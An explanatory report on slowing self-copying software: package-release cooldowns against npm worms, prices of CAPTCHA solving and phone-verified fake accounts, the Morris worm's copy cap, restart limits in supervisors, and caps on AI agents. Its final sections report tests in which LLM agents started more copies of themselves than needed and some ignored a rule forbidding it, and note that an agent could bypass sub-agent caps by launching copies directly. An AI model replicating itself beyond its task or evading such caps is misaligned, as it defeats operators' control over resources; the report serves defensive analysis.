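Some systems already use similar delays. Gem.coop, a server for packages in the Ruby language, offers a version of its catalogue that holds back new releases for 48 hours. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, first releases new software to people who have chosen to use its "unstable" branch, then usually moves it to a testing branch after 2 to 10 days.

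### Urgent fixes and dormant code

A wait delays good releases as well as bad ones. Savio's *Dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes a project that automatically checks for known flaws. When a package's maintainers fix a flaw, the check requires the fixed version at once, but the wait blocks its installation. The project can't release anything until somebody intervenes, and meanwhile keeps using vulnerable code. Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* recommends Woodruff's idea but raises the same concern about late fixes.

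The usual answer is to exempt security fixes from the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, never delays updates that fix a published security flaw. Hex, the installer for the Elixir language, lifts the wait automatically when the version in use has a known flaw, and Ruby's Bundler lets a developer set the wait to zero for one installation. These exemptions deal with most of Savio's objection, but they depend on somebody announcing the flaw, so a fix that is released quietly still has to wait.

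Attackers can also hide code that does nothing until the wait is over. In 2024 a trusted maintainer's backdoor in xz, a compression program, went unnoticed for about five weeks. GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against such attacks. In a discussion of Woodruff's post *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, one participant called a malicious maintainer the nightmare scenario because the deception can last indefinitely, but suspected that such attacks are far rarer than less serious ones.

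Dormancy hinders a worm much more than it hinders a backdoor, because every new generation of the worm has to wait again. Suppose a worm escapes notice for eight days each time, long enough to outlast a one-week wait. Even if each copy then makes ten more, the outbreak doubles only every 2.4 days, compared with about once an hour for ChainDrop. A staffed security team can roughly keep up with clean-ups at that speed, and it also has eight days to find each generation before it spreads.

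An attacker can also try to make new code look old. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes attacks that redirected existing version labels to malicious code, which an age check would accept. According to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026), the project behind Composer, PHP's package installer, postponed introducing a cooldown because publishers controlled the dates it relied on, so an attacker could have backdated a release to avoid the wait. The date has to come from the library's own clock, for the same reason that a rate limit works best on a machine the worm doesn't control.

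### Limits on publishing

GitHub has also tried to make stolen publishing credentials less useful. Many projects publish automatically with a token, a long string of characters that works like a password. After the first Shai-Hulud wave, GitHub planned to make these tokens expire after seven days, according to *GitHub is finally tightening up security around npm following multiple attacks*. In November 2025 it stopped issuing the oldest type (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025).

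Shorter token lifetimes do little to slow a worm's initial spread. A seven-day token stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, and ChainDrop needed only minutes to use what it stole. Shorter lifetimes help after a clean-up, because stolen tokens that nobody cancelled expire within a week, so an attacker can't use them to restart the outbreak months later.

GitHub also encourages trusted publishing, which removes many of the credentials a worm could steal by giving a project's build system a temporary credential for each release instead of a long-lived token. Trusted publishing didn't prevent ChainDrop's first releases, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account and used the project's normal release process. The worm then spread to other organisations with credentials it had stolen from their build systems.

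Requiring a person to approve each release is a much stronger brake. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to choose staged publishing, which holds a new version until somebody approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a security key. A worm with only the build system's credentials can prepare infected versions but can't release them. In the growth model, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls to almost zero, unless the maintainer approves the release without checking it. But a worm can still spread through projects that don't use staged publishing.

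GitHub is gradually making that step harder to avoid. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), certain tokens can no longer change account settings without a second proof of identity. In January 2027, the same tokens are due to lose the ability to publish directly and will only be able to submit a version for approval.

npm also has two time-based limits. Since June 2026, it has frozen publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react to a takeover. Since October, a new trusted-publishing arrangement also expires if nobody uses it successfully within 48 hours (Smith, 2026, *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations*). This removes unused permissions that an attacker might find later.

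None of these measures caps the number of versions an account may publish in an hour. Such a cap would have reduced the number of packages ChainDrop infected, since the worm released versions of 141 ServiceTitan packages. It would have done less to protect other developers, because a single popular package can reach many of them. A cap could also delay honest projects, which often release dozens of packages together.

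In July 2026 npm stopped running packages' installation scripts without the user's approval. This removed the quickest way for a worm to start. Within a week, Microsoft (2026) identified an attack on the AsyncAPI packages whose malicious code ran when a program loaded the package, so it didn't need an installation script. ChainDrop still relied on installation scripts in August, which suggests that many of its victims had older software or had allowed the scripts.

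### Adoption and measured effects

By the autumn of 2026, many installers offered a wait as an option, but fewer applied one by default. Yarn, Bun and npm added the setting within six months of pnpm. The three main Python installers have it too, and Composer added it on 29 October. Gooding (2026) reported the same month, in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, that Rust 1.100 would include an optional wait.

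A default wait covers more developers than an optional one, because many never change their settings. Since April, pnpm has by default waited 24 hours before installing a new release, according to Robert, but npm's own installer still has no default wait. Dependabot adopted a three-day default in July, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). That wait applies to the updates Dependabot proposes, but a developer can still manually install a version released ten minutes earlier.

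A setting can also fail without anyone noticing. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that in one attack, on the developer tool Nx, an old copy of pnpm ignored the minimum release age. The latest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

The evidence on the drawbacks of waiting is better than the evidence on its benefits. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a server placed between one company and the public package libraries to enforce a seven-day wait. In its first twelve days, the server blocked 71 downloads, about six a day, and the ones Jurković checked were all ordinary releases. This is to be expected over such a short period, since malicious versions are rare among the packages a company uses.

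Aikido says its 24-hour minimum stopped installations of Shai-Hulud packages that were still available on npm. This shows that the mechanism works, but Aikido sells the product and gives no infection rates. GitHub's July summary of its new limits also includes no figures on their effect. ChainDrop spread to more than a dozen organisations three weeks after Dependabot's new default, so coverage was still incomplete. The spread doesn't show how much worse the outbreak would have been without the waits. Comparing infection rates among projects with and without a wait would measure the benefit more directly.

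## The price of a new account: CAPTCHAs, phone checks and fake-account markets

The npm worms spread through stolen accounts. A self-copying program that can't steal enough accounts has to open new ones, because getting an email address, publishing code or renting a server usually requires an account. If all its copies shared one account, the provider could apply a single limit to all of them or cut them all off by closing the account. Separate accounts avoid this, but then each new copy needs at least one of its own.

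Online services try to make bulk registration expensive. They may ask a new user to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, or to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers of fake accounts specialise in getting past these checks, and competition between them keeps the price of an account close to the cost of the cheapest method they have found. The price therefore shows how much the checks hinder bulk registration in practice.

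### People who solve CAPTCHAs for a living

In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied companies that solve CAPTCHAs for paying customers. The customer's software sends the puzzle, and a worker, usually in a low-wage country, types the answer. For up to four months, the researchers sent a puzzle every five minutes to eight of these companies, which charged $1 to $20 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and seven of the eight got 86–89% right.

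Workers who solved CAPTCHAs earned as much as $10 per thousand in 2007, but by 2010 a typical offer was $0.75. Software could not easily compete at that price. A program that cost $10,000 to write would have to solve 20 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before then. These changes hindered human solvers much less. After Microsoft introduced a puzzle that required telling cats from dogs, a solving company took about five weeks to offer it, at $4 per thousand instead of its usual $2.

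At $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of an account. Spam for medicines earned about a thousandth of a cent per message, so a new webmail account earned back the cost of its CAPTCHA after about 100 messages. Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs don't keep determined attackers out, but do make the least efficient ones unprofitable. They advised services to save more expensive checks for when an account would start to make money. Google was already doing something similar by asking for a phone code only when a sign-up looked suspicious. Anecdotal evidence suggested that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price.

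### How well AI models solve CAPTCHAs

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested people and AI agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and every agent did far worse. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) then tested seven models on 18 types. The best model, GPT-5, solved 60.7% of the puzzles on the first attempt. On 11 of the types, the models averaged more than 40%. A solver with a 40% chance per attempt will succeed 78% of the time if it gets three tries.

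The models' success rate stayed below 20% on six types of puzzle, mostly because they couldn't count or point precisely enough. In one puzzle that involved adding up dice, GPT-5 explained the rules correctly but answered 92 instead of 69. The researchers redesigned an animal-recognition puzzle to exploit this weakness, and the strongest models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

By June 2026 the best agent was doing much better on ordinary puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on plain web pages, 79% on cluttered pages and 62% on harder versions of five of the types. Many websites also examine how a visitor moves and clicks. When the researchers added a simplified check of this kind to eight types, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 45%.

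A check that stops an agent 55% of the time is still weak if the agent can keep trying, because at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time. A limit on failed attempts therefore matters as much as the puzzle. The 2025 and 2026 tests used different puzzles, so their scores can't be compared to measure how fast agents are improving. Companies have released stronger models since those tests.

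AI's improvement at solving CAPTCHAs has a limited effect on the price of an account, because people already solve them cheaply. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could solve the easier types for less than ten cents each, compared with 0.5 to 2 cents for a human service. A puzzle that no AI model could solve would still cost an attacker only what a worker charges. AI could have a larger effect on how many CAPTCHAs an attacker can solve. In 2010 human solvers could handle about a million a day, whereas an attacker can run a model on as many machines as they can pay for.

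### Buying 121,000 Twitter accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, with Twitter's permission, for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). They ordered every two weeks where they could, from June 2012 to April 2013. Prices ranged from 1 to 20 cents per account, with a median of 4 cents, and 90% of orders arrived within three days.

The purchases also showed what individual checks added to the price. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, and those without cost $30. Twitter asked for a CAPTCHA only when several registrations came from the same internet address. The sellers failed 92% of the CAPTCHAs they faced, but they avoided most by spreading registrations over thousands of addresses, probably those of hijacked computers. Phone checks seemed to add much more to the price. The sellers advertised Facebook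 accounts for about 10 cents each without phone verification and 45 cents to $1.50 with it, though the researchers didn't test those accounts.

Thomas and colleagues then used patterns in the accounts' names and registration data to find several million more from the same sellers. Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of the sellers' accounts, including those waiting to be sold. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended on delivery. Of the accounts they bought two weeks later, 54% were.

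Advertised prices hardly changed, but buyers got fewer working accounts for their money. At the median price, and without free replacements, a working account would have cost about 40 cents just after the suspensions and 9 cents two weeks later. The suspensions destroyed the sellers' stock but didn't make new accounts harder to register, so the stock began to recover, much as Mirai reinfected devices that owners had only rebooted.

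### How sellers found cheap phone numbers

A phone check is only as expensive as the cheapest number the service accepts. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014), in *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse. Sellers charged $85 to $500 per thousand, compared with about $8 for Yahoo accounts, but the market price of phone-verified accounts fell by 30–40% during the study.

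The main reason seems to have been free internet phone services, which gave a number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA. Google also let several accounts share a number. According to the slides for the study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, sellers could get 25 accounts from a single CAPTCHA. This method, which no longer works, produced 60–80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. For those accounts, the phone check added less to the cost than a CAPTCHA.

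Sellers could also buy SIM cards in bulk for 14 to 42 cents each, or pay somebody about 20 cents to receive a code and pass it on. Some websites publish the text messages sent to shared numbers. *Characterizing the Security of the SMS Ecosystem with Public Gateways* (Reaves, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) found that people mainly use these sites to get around phone checks.

In January Google blocked the free numbers that sellers had been getting by solving CAPTCHAs. It also allowed only one account per number for other known internet phone numbers and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts in April, only 12% used the phone company that had supplied 80% before. Sellers had, however, found some new internet phone services.

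The limit on accounts per phone number matters because sellers can spread the cost of a number over several accounts. A 42-cent SIM card adds about 8 cents to the cost of each account if it can verify five, but the full 42 cents if Google accepts it only once. Thomas and colleagues recommended that services watch market prices, since a sudden fall can be a sign that a check is failing.

### Prices around the world

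The University of Cambridge now publishes such prices daily. Its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers the cost of receiving a verification code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The researchers found 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and focused on the top ten. The index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve. Sellers had to make their prices and stock freely available to software and offer codes of similar quality, according to the selection rules quoted in beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index*.

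The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025 for one text-message verification, not a finished account.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
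| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". But a listed price can be misleading, because some codes don't work. The researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, while a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's.

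The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. They argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage large-scale manipulation. The price comparison only partly supports this, because countries differ in many other ways and buyers can often choose a number from a cheaper country. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections, and few readers will notice. After Russia banned registrations on behalf of others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

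National rules should work better on platforms where a phone number's country matters. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone who wants to look local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms, which run large banks of SIM cards, in April 2025. Comparing British prices before and after the law takes effect would give much better evidence than comparing countries.

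### What 10,000 accounts cost

Phone codes for 10,000 accounts cost $800 at the lowest national average in the index and $49,300 at the highest. To break even, a buyer whose codes all work and who has no other costs needs each account to earn 8 cents in the first case and $4.93 in the second before the service closes it. The table converts these amounts into numbers of spam messages, using the old estimate of a thousandth of a cent per message.

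| Check | Cost per account | Cost of 10,000 | Messages per account to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest CAPTCHA service, 2010 | $0.001 | $10 | 100 |
| Phone code, Russia | $0.08 | $800 | 8,000 |
| Phone code, United States | $0.26 | $2,600 | 26,000 |
| Phone code, Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 | 493,000 |

If a service closes spamming accounts after 1,000 messages, requiring phone verification at signup would make spam unprofitable even for spammers who buy the cheapest codes, but a CAPTCHA alone would not.

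The same reasoning applies to the self-funding copy in the growth model, which saved €0.50 an hour and paid €50 for each successor. If a euro is worth a dollar, buying one account per successor at the Japanese price of $4.93 lengthens the doubling time only from 69 to 76 hours. The price has far more effect if the service keeps closing the copy's accounts, because the copy must then keep buying new ones. It loses money if its accounts last less than about ten hours at $4.93 each, or less than about ten minutes at 8 cents each.

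### What the checks cost honest users

A visual puzzle shuts out blind people unless the website offers an alternative. Sighted people fail too, about one time in fifteen in the tests for *Open CaptchaWorld*. If a site makes its puzzles harder as AI models improve, it will probably turn away more people too.

Phone checks exclude people who have no phone and cause problems for those who share one. They also give the service a number that can link a person's accounts. Where buying a SIM card requires identification, the number can be traced to a legal identity, which may be dangerous for someone who criticises a government. The identification rules that may make fake accounts expensive in Japan and Australia also make it harder for honest people to stay anonymous.

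Blocking the phone companies that account sellers use would often do more harm than good. In the data Thomas and colleagues examined, only 41% of registrations through the most abused internet phone company were legitimate, but the share was 91–99% for the other seven companies at the top of the list, mostly ordinary mobile networks in India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Blocking one of those networks would have turned away 10 to 99 honest users for every fake account. Google's limit of one account per number was milder, but it still affected families who shared a phone.

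### One credential per person

A proof-of-personhood credential would let services limit accounts per person instead of per phone number. An issuer, such as a government or a company that scans irises, checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The credential then generates a different code for each service, but always the same code for the same service. A service can use the code to refuse a second account without learning the person's name, and two services can't match their users by comparing codes.

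The main argument for such credentials is that an attacker can't create more people. An AI model that gets better at solving CAPTCHAs still can't pass as 10,000 different people if the issuer checks properly. Credentials could also slow the return of fake accounts after a clean-up. Sellers of fake Twitter accounts restocked quickly because they could get fresh email and internet addresses. If a closed account still counted towards its owner's limit, each replacement would need another person's credential.

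However, a credential shows only that a person obtained it, not that the same person is using the account. If people solve a thousand CAPTCHAs for less than a dollar, some will probably sell or rent their credentials. China's identity checks give a rough idea of the price. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that advertised identity-verified TikTok accounts for about $3.20 each, less than the average price of a phone code in Japan. The advertisement doesn't show that the accounts worked or how the seller obtained them. At that price, 10,000 accounts would cost $32,000, enough to deter most spammers but not a well-funded campaign. A careless or corrupt issuer could push the price much lower for every service that accepts its credentials.

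Mistakes would also be more serious than with a CAPTCHA, because someone whom the issuer wrongly rejects, or whose credential is stolen, could lose access to many services at once. People who lack identity documents or don't want to give a company their biometric data would face the same problem. Many people also have good reasons to keep several accounts, such as separating work from private life. A service could allow five per person, but each credential an attacker bought would then let them create five fake accounts.

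Services could accept other evidence from people without a credential, such as a refundable deposit or a long period of tight limits on the account's activity. That would exclude fewer people, but attackers could use those options too, so the price of a fake account would depend on whichever option was cheapest for them.

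## Caps on restarts and copies: process supervisors and AI agent tests

An account limit affects only copies that need something from an outside service. The computer that runs the copies can limit them directly, by capping how many run at once or how often a stopped copy may restart. An early internet worm contained a cap of this kind, which its author wrote to keep it from being noticed.

### The Morris worm

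Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the worm on 2 November 1988. The appeal ruling in his criminal case, *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), explains the design. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so a new copy was supposed to check whether another was already there. But administrators could have kept the worm out by making their computers falsely report that they had a copy, so Morris programmed it to copy itself anyway one out of every seven times it got that response.

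The court describes the worm as copying itself every seventh time it received a "yes". In the reconstructed code, according to *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), one new copy in seven instead skipped the check and became "immortal", meaning that no later check could remove it. When two other copies met, a random draw decided which of them would stop.

Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* gives a timeline for the main computer of the University of Utah's computer science department. The computer's load, the average number of jobs running or waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of the evening.

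| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:49 | The worm infects the computer |
| 21:21 | Load reaches 5 |
| 22:01 | Load reaches 16 |
| 22:06 | The computer reaches its limit of 100 processes and becomes unusable |
| 22:20 | An administrator kills the copies |
| 22:41 | Load reaches 27 after reinfection |
| 22:49 | The administrator shuts the computer down |
| 23:21 | Load reaches 37, although the administrator keeps killing copies |

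The worm took 77 minutes to fill the computer the first time. After the clean-up, the load passed its earlier readings within 21 minutes because infected machines elsewhere kept sending new copies, as also happened later with Mirai.

By a rough calculation, a one-in-seven exception still lets copies build up quickly. Suppose that all the machines in a network are already infected, and that each copy puts a new copy on one of them every 2.5 minutes, the total length of the pauses in each round of the worm's program. With no check, the number of copies would double every 1.7 minutes. A check that removed six of every seven new copies would increase the doubling time sevenfold, to about 12 minutes. The average machine would still go from one copy to 100 in about 80 minutes.

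That is close to the 77 minutes at Utah, partly by luck. The calculation leaves out the time each copy spent on its attacks, which slowed the worm, and several other flaws that made the cap less effective. A copy that lost the draw did a good deal more work before it quit. Every new copy tried to infect another machine before its first check. Copies also started without their parent's list of infected machines, so they kept attacking the same ones.

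Morris had expected ordinary shutdowns to clear out surplus copies, since people typically switched such computers off every week or two. At one doubling every 12 minutes, a week allows 840 doublings.

A check without exceptions would have kept the worm to about one copy per machine and given administrators the simple defence that Morris was worried about. It would not have stopped the worm from reaching new machines.

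### Limits on running processes

The Utah computer's limit of 100 processes stopped the worm's copies from multiplying further there. But the worm had used up the available process slots, so nobody else could work. Operating systems can avoid this by giving each user a separate limit, which leaves room for everyone else when one user's programs start too many processes.

These limits are the usual defence against fork bombs, programs that endlessly start copies of themselves on one computer. If every copy starts another at each step, the number of copies doubles each time and passes 60,000 after 16 steps, which can take less than a second. Once the user reaches the limit, no copy can start another.

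On Linux, the default limit on each user's processes is half the total number of threads the system allows, which depends on the computer's memory. With 16 gigabytes, the limit is roughly 63,000, and a fork bomb can make the computer unusable long before reaching it. Administrators of shared computers therefore often set much lower limits. The limit normally doesn't apply to the administrator account, so it doesn't stop a fork bomb running with that account's rights.

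A limit on the number of running processes doesn't make clean-up easier. If an administrator kills the copies one at a time, the remaining copies immediately replace them. The administrator has to pause all the copies before killing them.

### Limits on restarts

Many computers run a supervisor, a program that restarts other programs when they stop. A supervisor needs a restart cap because a program with a serious fault will fail again as soon as it starts. The table lists the default limits of three widely used supervisors. Erlang is a programming language originally built for telephone exchanges, systemd manages background services on most Linux computers, and Kubernetes runs programs across a group of computers called a cluster.

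| Supervisor | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erlang | 1 restart in 5 seconds | The supervisor stops all its programs and then itself |
| systemd | 5 starts in 10 seconds | The service stays stopped |
| Kubernetes | Waits of 10, 20, 40 seconds and so on, up to 5 minutes | Kubernetes tries again every 5 minutes |

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which it groups into units called Pods. If a container keeps failing, Kubernetes waits longer between restarts, up to a limit. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the wait returns to its starting value once the container has run for ten minutes without problems. A container that fails as soon as it starts gets about 15 restarts in the first hour and 12 in every hour after that, compared with 3,600 an hour if it restarted every second.

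Erlang and systemd stop restarting a program altogether, but only if it fails repeatedly in quick succession. A service that fails every three seconds never reaches systemd's limit, so it can restart 1,200 times an hour, and an Erlang program that fails every six seconds can restart 600 times. Slow worms also get past Williamson's throttle by staying under its limit.

Erlang supervisors can also supervise other supervisors, which multiplies the number of attempts. With three levels that each allow one restart, a program that fails immediately can start eight times before the top supervisor shuts down.

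Engineers built these limits to deal with faults, not attackers. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603* (2024), a proposal to shorten the waits, reports that early contributors aimed only to slow down misbehaving containers. By default, one computer in a cluster runs up to 110 Pods. If all of them were failing, restarting each every second instead of every ten seconds would raise requests to the cluster's central server from about 550 to 5,500 every ten seconds.

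A worm that works properly doesn't keep crashing, so it never reaches a restart limit. A supervisor can help it survive. If a defender kills a copy that has been running in a container for more than ten minutes, Kubernetes will normally restart it within about ten seconds. The growing wait between restarts matters only if defenders keep killing the same copy. A scanner that killed it one minute after every start would soon limit it to running one minute in six.

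Even then, the wait applies only to restarts within the same Pod on the same computer, so a new Pod starts without one. Some Kubernetes users run tools that delete Pods whose containers have built up a wait, so that new Pods can replace them. A program with the same permissions could avoid the wait in the same way.

Users have asked for shorter waits, and a request for more flexible rules drew over 250 positive reactions. Some game servers stop on purpose after each session and need to restart immediately. In large AI training jobs, one stopped Pod can delay all the others. *KEP-4603* therefore offers an optional schedule in which the wait starts at one second and grows to at most one minute, allowing about 64 restarts in the first hour.

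A separate setting lets operators choose the longest wait before a restart for each computer. *KEP-5593*, by lauralorenz and hankfreund, lists the setting as reaching beta in Kubernetes 1.35. At the minimum of one second, a failing container could restart almost 3,600 times an hour, and the copy in the scanner example would be running 98% of the time.

### Do AI agents make too many copies?

A restart limit does not stop an AI agent with permission to manage a cluster from starting new copies of itself. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured the ability of 32 AI systems to copy themselves when told to, and 11 succeeded. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to everyday use by giving agents tasks that never mentioned copying and counting how often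 they made more copies than they needed.

The agents worked in an isolated Kubernetes cluster that imitated a real one. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 variants of models from 2024 and 2025, with ten trials of each in two scenarios:

- **Load balancing:** The agent ran as an online service that was receiving too many requests, and its task was to bring the service back to a healthy state. Starting more copies was a legitimate solution, and three copies were enough.
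- **Termination:** An automated process kept reducing the number of copies to save resources. The agent's task was to keep the service available.

The table gives the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than necessary, for nine of the variants and for all 21 together.

| Model | Load balancing | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 70% |
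| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| All 21 variants | 34% | 32% |

Fourteen variants made too many copies at least once in the load-balancing scenario, and eleven did in the termination scenario. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents have a pronounced tendency to copy themselves uncontrollably. That overstates the results, because only seven variants made too many copies in at least half of the load-balancing trials, and eight in at least half of the termination trials.

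The two scenarios often gave opposite results for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most restrained models in the first, but in the second it made too many copies more often than any other model. Qwen2.5-72B showed the reverse pattern. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's restraint in one kind of task to decide whether it needs a cap in another.

"Uncontrolled" also suggests more copies than the agents made. In the load-balancing scenario, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.6 copies per trial, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged exactly two, enough to reach the required total of three. The highest average was nine, for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the termination scenario, though the number varied widely between trials. These averages are only a rough guide, because the paper defines the count as all new copies in one place and as surplus copies in another.

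Agents may have started some of the extra copies out of ordinary caution. The instructions didn't specify that three copies were enough, and a human operator might also have started five to be safe. In the termination scenario, the instructions made continuous service the agent's main task, so extra copies don't show that a model was trying to preserve itself. Many of those copies also achieved little, as agents met the test's standard for keeping the service going in only 25 of 210 trials.

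Models that reasoned before acting seemed to copy less. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B made too many copies in five of ten load-balancing trials instead of seven, and Qwen3-32B in eight instead of ten. In one recorded case, when the load stayed high after the agent had started a second copy, it checked whether that copy was working before adding more. Such checks could plausibly explain the difference, but a difference of two trials in ten could easily be chance.

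### An instruction is not a cap

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the load-balancing test on four models with an added rule forbidding the agent to use or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Because every new copy uses resources, the rule effectively set a cap of zero new copies, but nothing enforced it.

| Model | Trials with copying, original task | With the rule | With the rule and a shutdown warning |
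|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet always obeyed the rule. The paper says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial, though never more than the original task needed. The rule also conflicted with the task, since an agent that obeyed it had no obvious way to reduce the load.

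The last column shows the results when the agent was also warned that it would be shut down and replaced if it failed. Zhang and colleagues take the change in o4-mini's results as a sign that a threat can override a restriction. The evidence is weak, because the warning version had only one more trial with copying, and two trials with too many copies instead of none. Even without the warning, three of the four models sometimes or always disobeyed the instruction, so an instruction alone can't serve as a cap.

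### What the tests leave out

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from the same laboratory, presents the termination scenario as a new experiment. Its results are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues for all 21 variants, so they aren't independent confirmation. The report tests newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for other risks, but its table of copying results doesn't include them.

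Both publications count the copies that one agent started. Neither reports whether those copies made more copies, which would turn a few extra copies into exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that added copies indefinitely on a user's cluster, but give no details.

The agents also had direct permission to start copies, with no quota, price or human approval required. Zhang and colleagues argue that this setup is realistic for individual developers and small teams, who often run agents without the access controls that large companies use. They leave the effect of such controls to future work, so their results show why an agent might need a cap but not how well one would work.

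Kubernetes can cap the number of Pods in one part of a cluster, but administrators have to set the cap. In the load-balancing test, a quota of three would have prevented surplus copies whatever the model did. However, a service that needed five copies would have stayed overloaded until somebody raised the quota.

### Caps per parent and caps on the total

Some agent products limit how many helpers an agent can start. In late 2025, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code could hand parts of a task to sub-agents, but those couldn't start sub-agents of their own. Other products limit the length of a run. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, stopped a run after ten turns unless the developer changed the setting. Paying for a hosted model in advance also caps a customer's spending, as long as automatic top-ups are off.

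These limits mainly prevent wasted time and money. How well they would contain runaway copying depends on what they count. Suppose each agent, including every new one, may start three others, and all of them keep running. The table compares this with a cap of 100 on the whole group.

| Generations after the first agent | Agents with a cap of three per parent | Agents with an added cap of 100 in total |
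|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 364 | 100 |
| 10 | 88,573 | 100 |

Every agent in the middle column stays within its limit. In the kp rule from the growth model, a cap per parent sets k, so any cap above one allows exponential growth if every attempt succeeds. Even a cap of one allows another agent in each generation. Under a cap on the total, by contrast, every new agent uses up part of a shared allowance.

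A limit on depth can turn a cap per parent into a cap on the total. If each agent may start ten others but those can't start any, the group can't exceed 11. With one more level it can reach 111, and with two more 1,111. Claude Code's rule therefore contained growth more than a limit on the number of sub-agents alone would have.

The same distinction applies to steps and spending. If every sub-agent gets its own allowance of ten turns, a thousand sub-agents can take 10,000 turns. If they instead share a $100 budget and each costs at least $2 to run, at most 50 can ever run.

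These caps work only if the counter includes every copy the agent can start. An agent that can run commands may be able to launch a copy as an ordinary program, bypassing the product's sub-agent feature and its limit. A limit in the operating system or the cluster would still apply to that copy, as would a spending cap if the copy used the same paid account.

The effect of a total cap after a clean-up also depends on whether it counts the copies running now or all the copies ever started. With a cap of 100 running copies, a single survivor can restore the whole group, because every removal frees a place. A lifetime budget of 100 starts prevents any replacement once it is used up. The Kubernetes restart rule sets no lifetime budget, so a container that keeps failing still gets 288 restarts a day for as long as its Pod exists.

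A lifetime budget is less convenient, because a legitimate service that runs for months will eventually use it up and need a person to renew it. The budget also has to be tied to something harder for a copy to replace than a cheap account.

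## AI agents that rent computers or call a hosted model

An AI agent that rents its own servers needs an account and has to pay for as long as it runs. An agent that calls a hosted model also depends on the provider to answer every request. Costs and provider limits should therefore slow these agents more than other self-copying software, unless the agents can make someone else pay.

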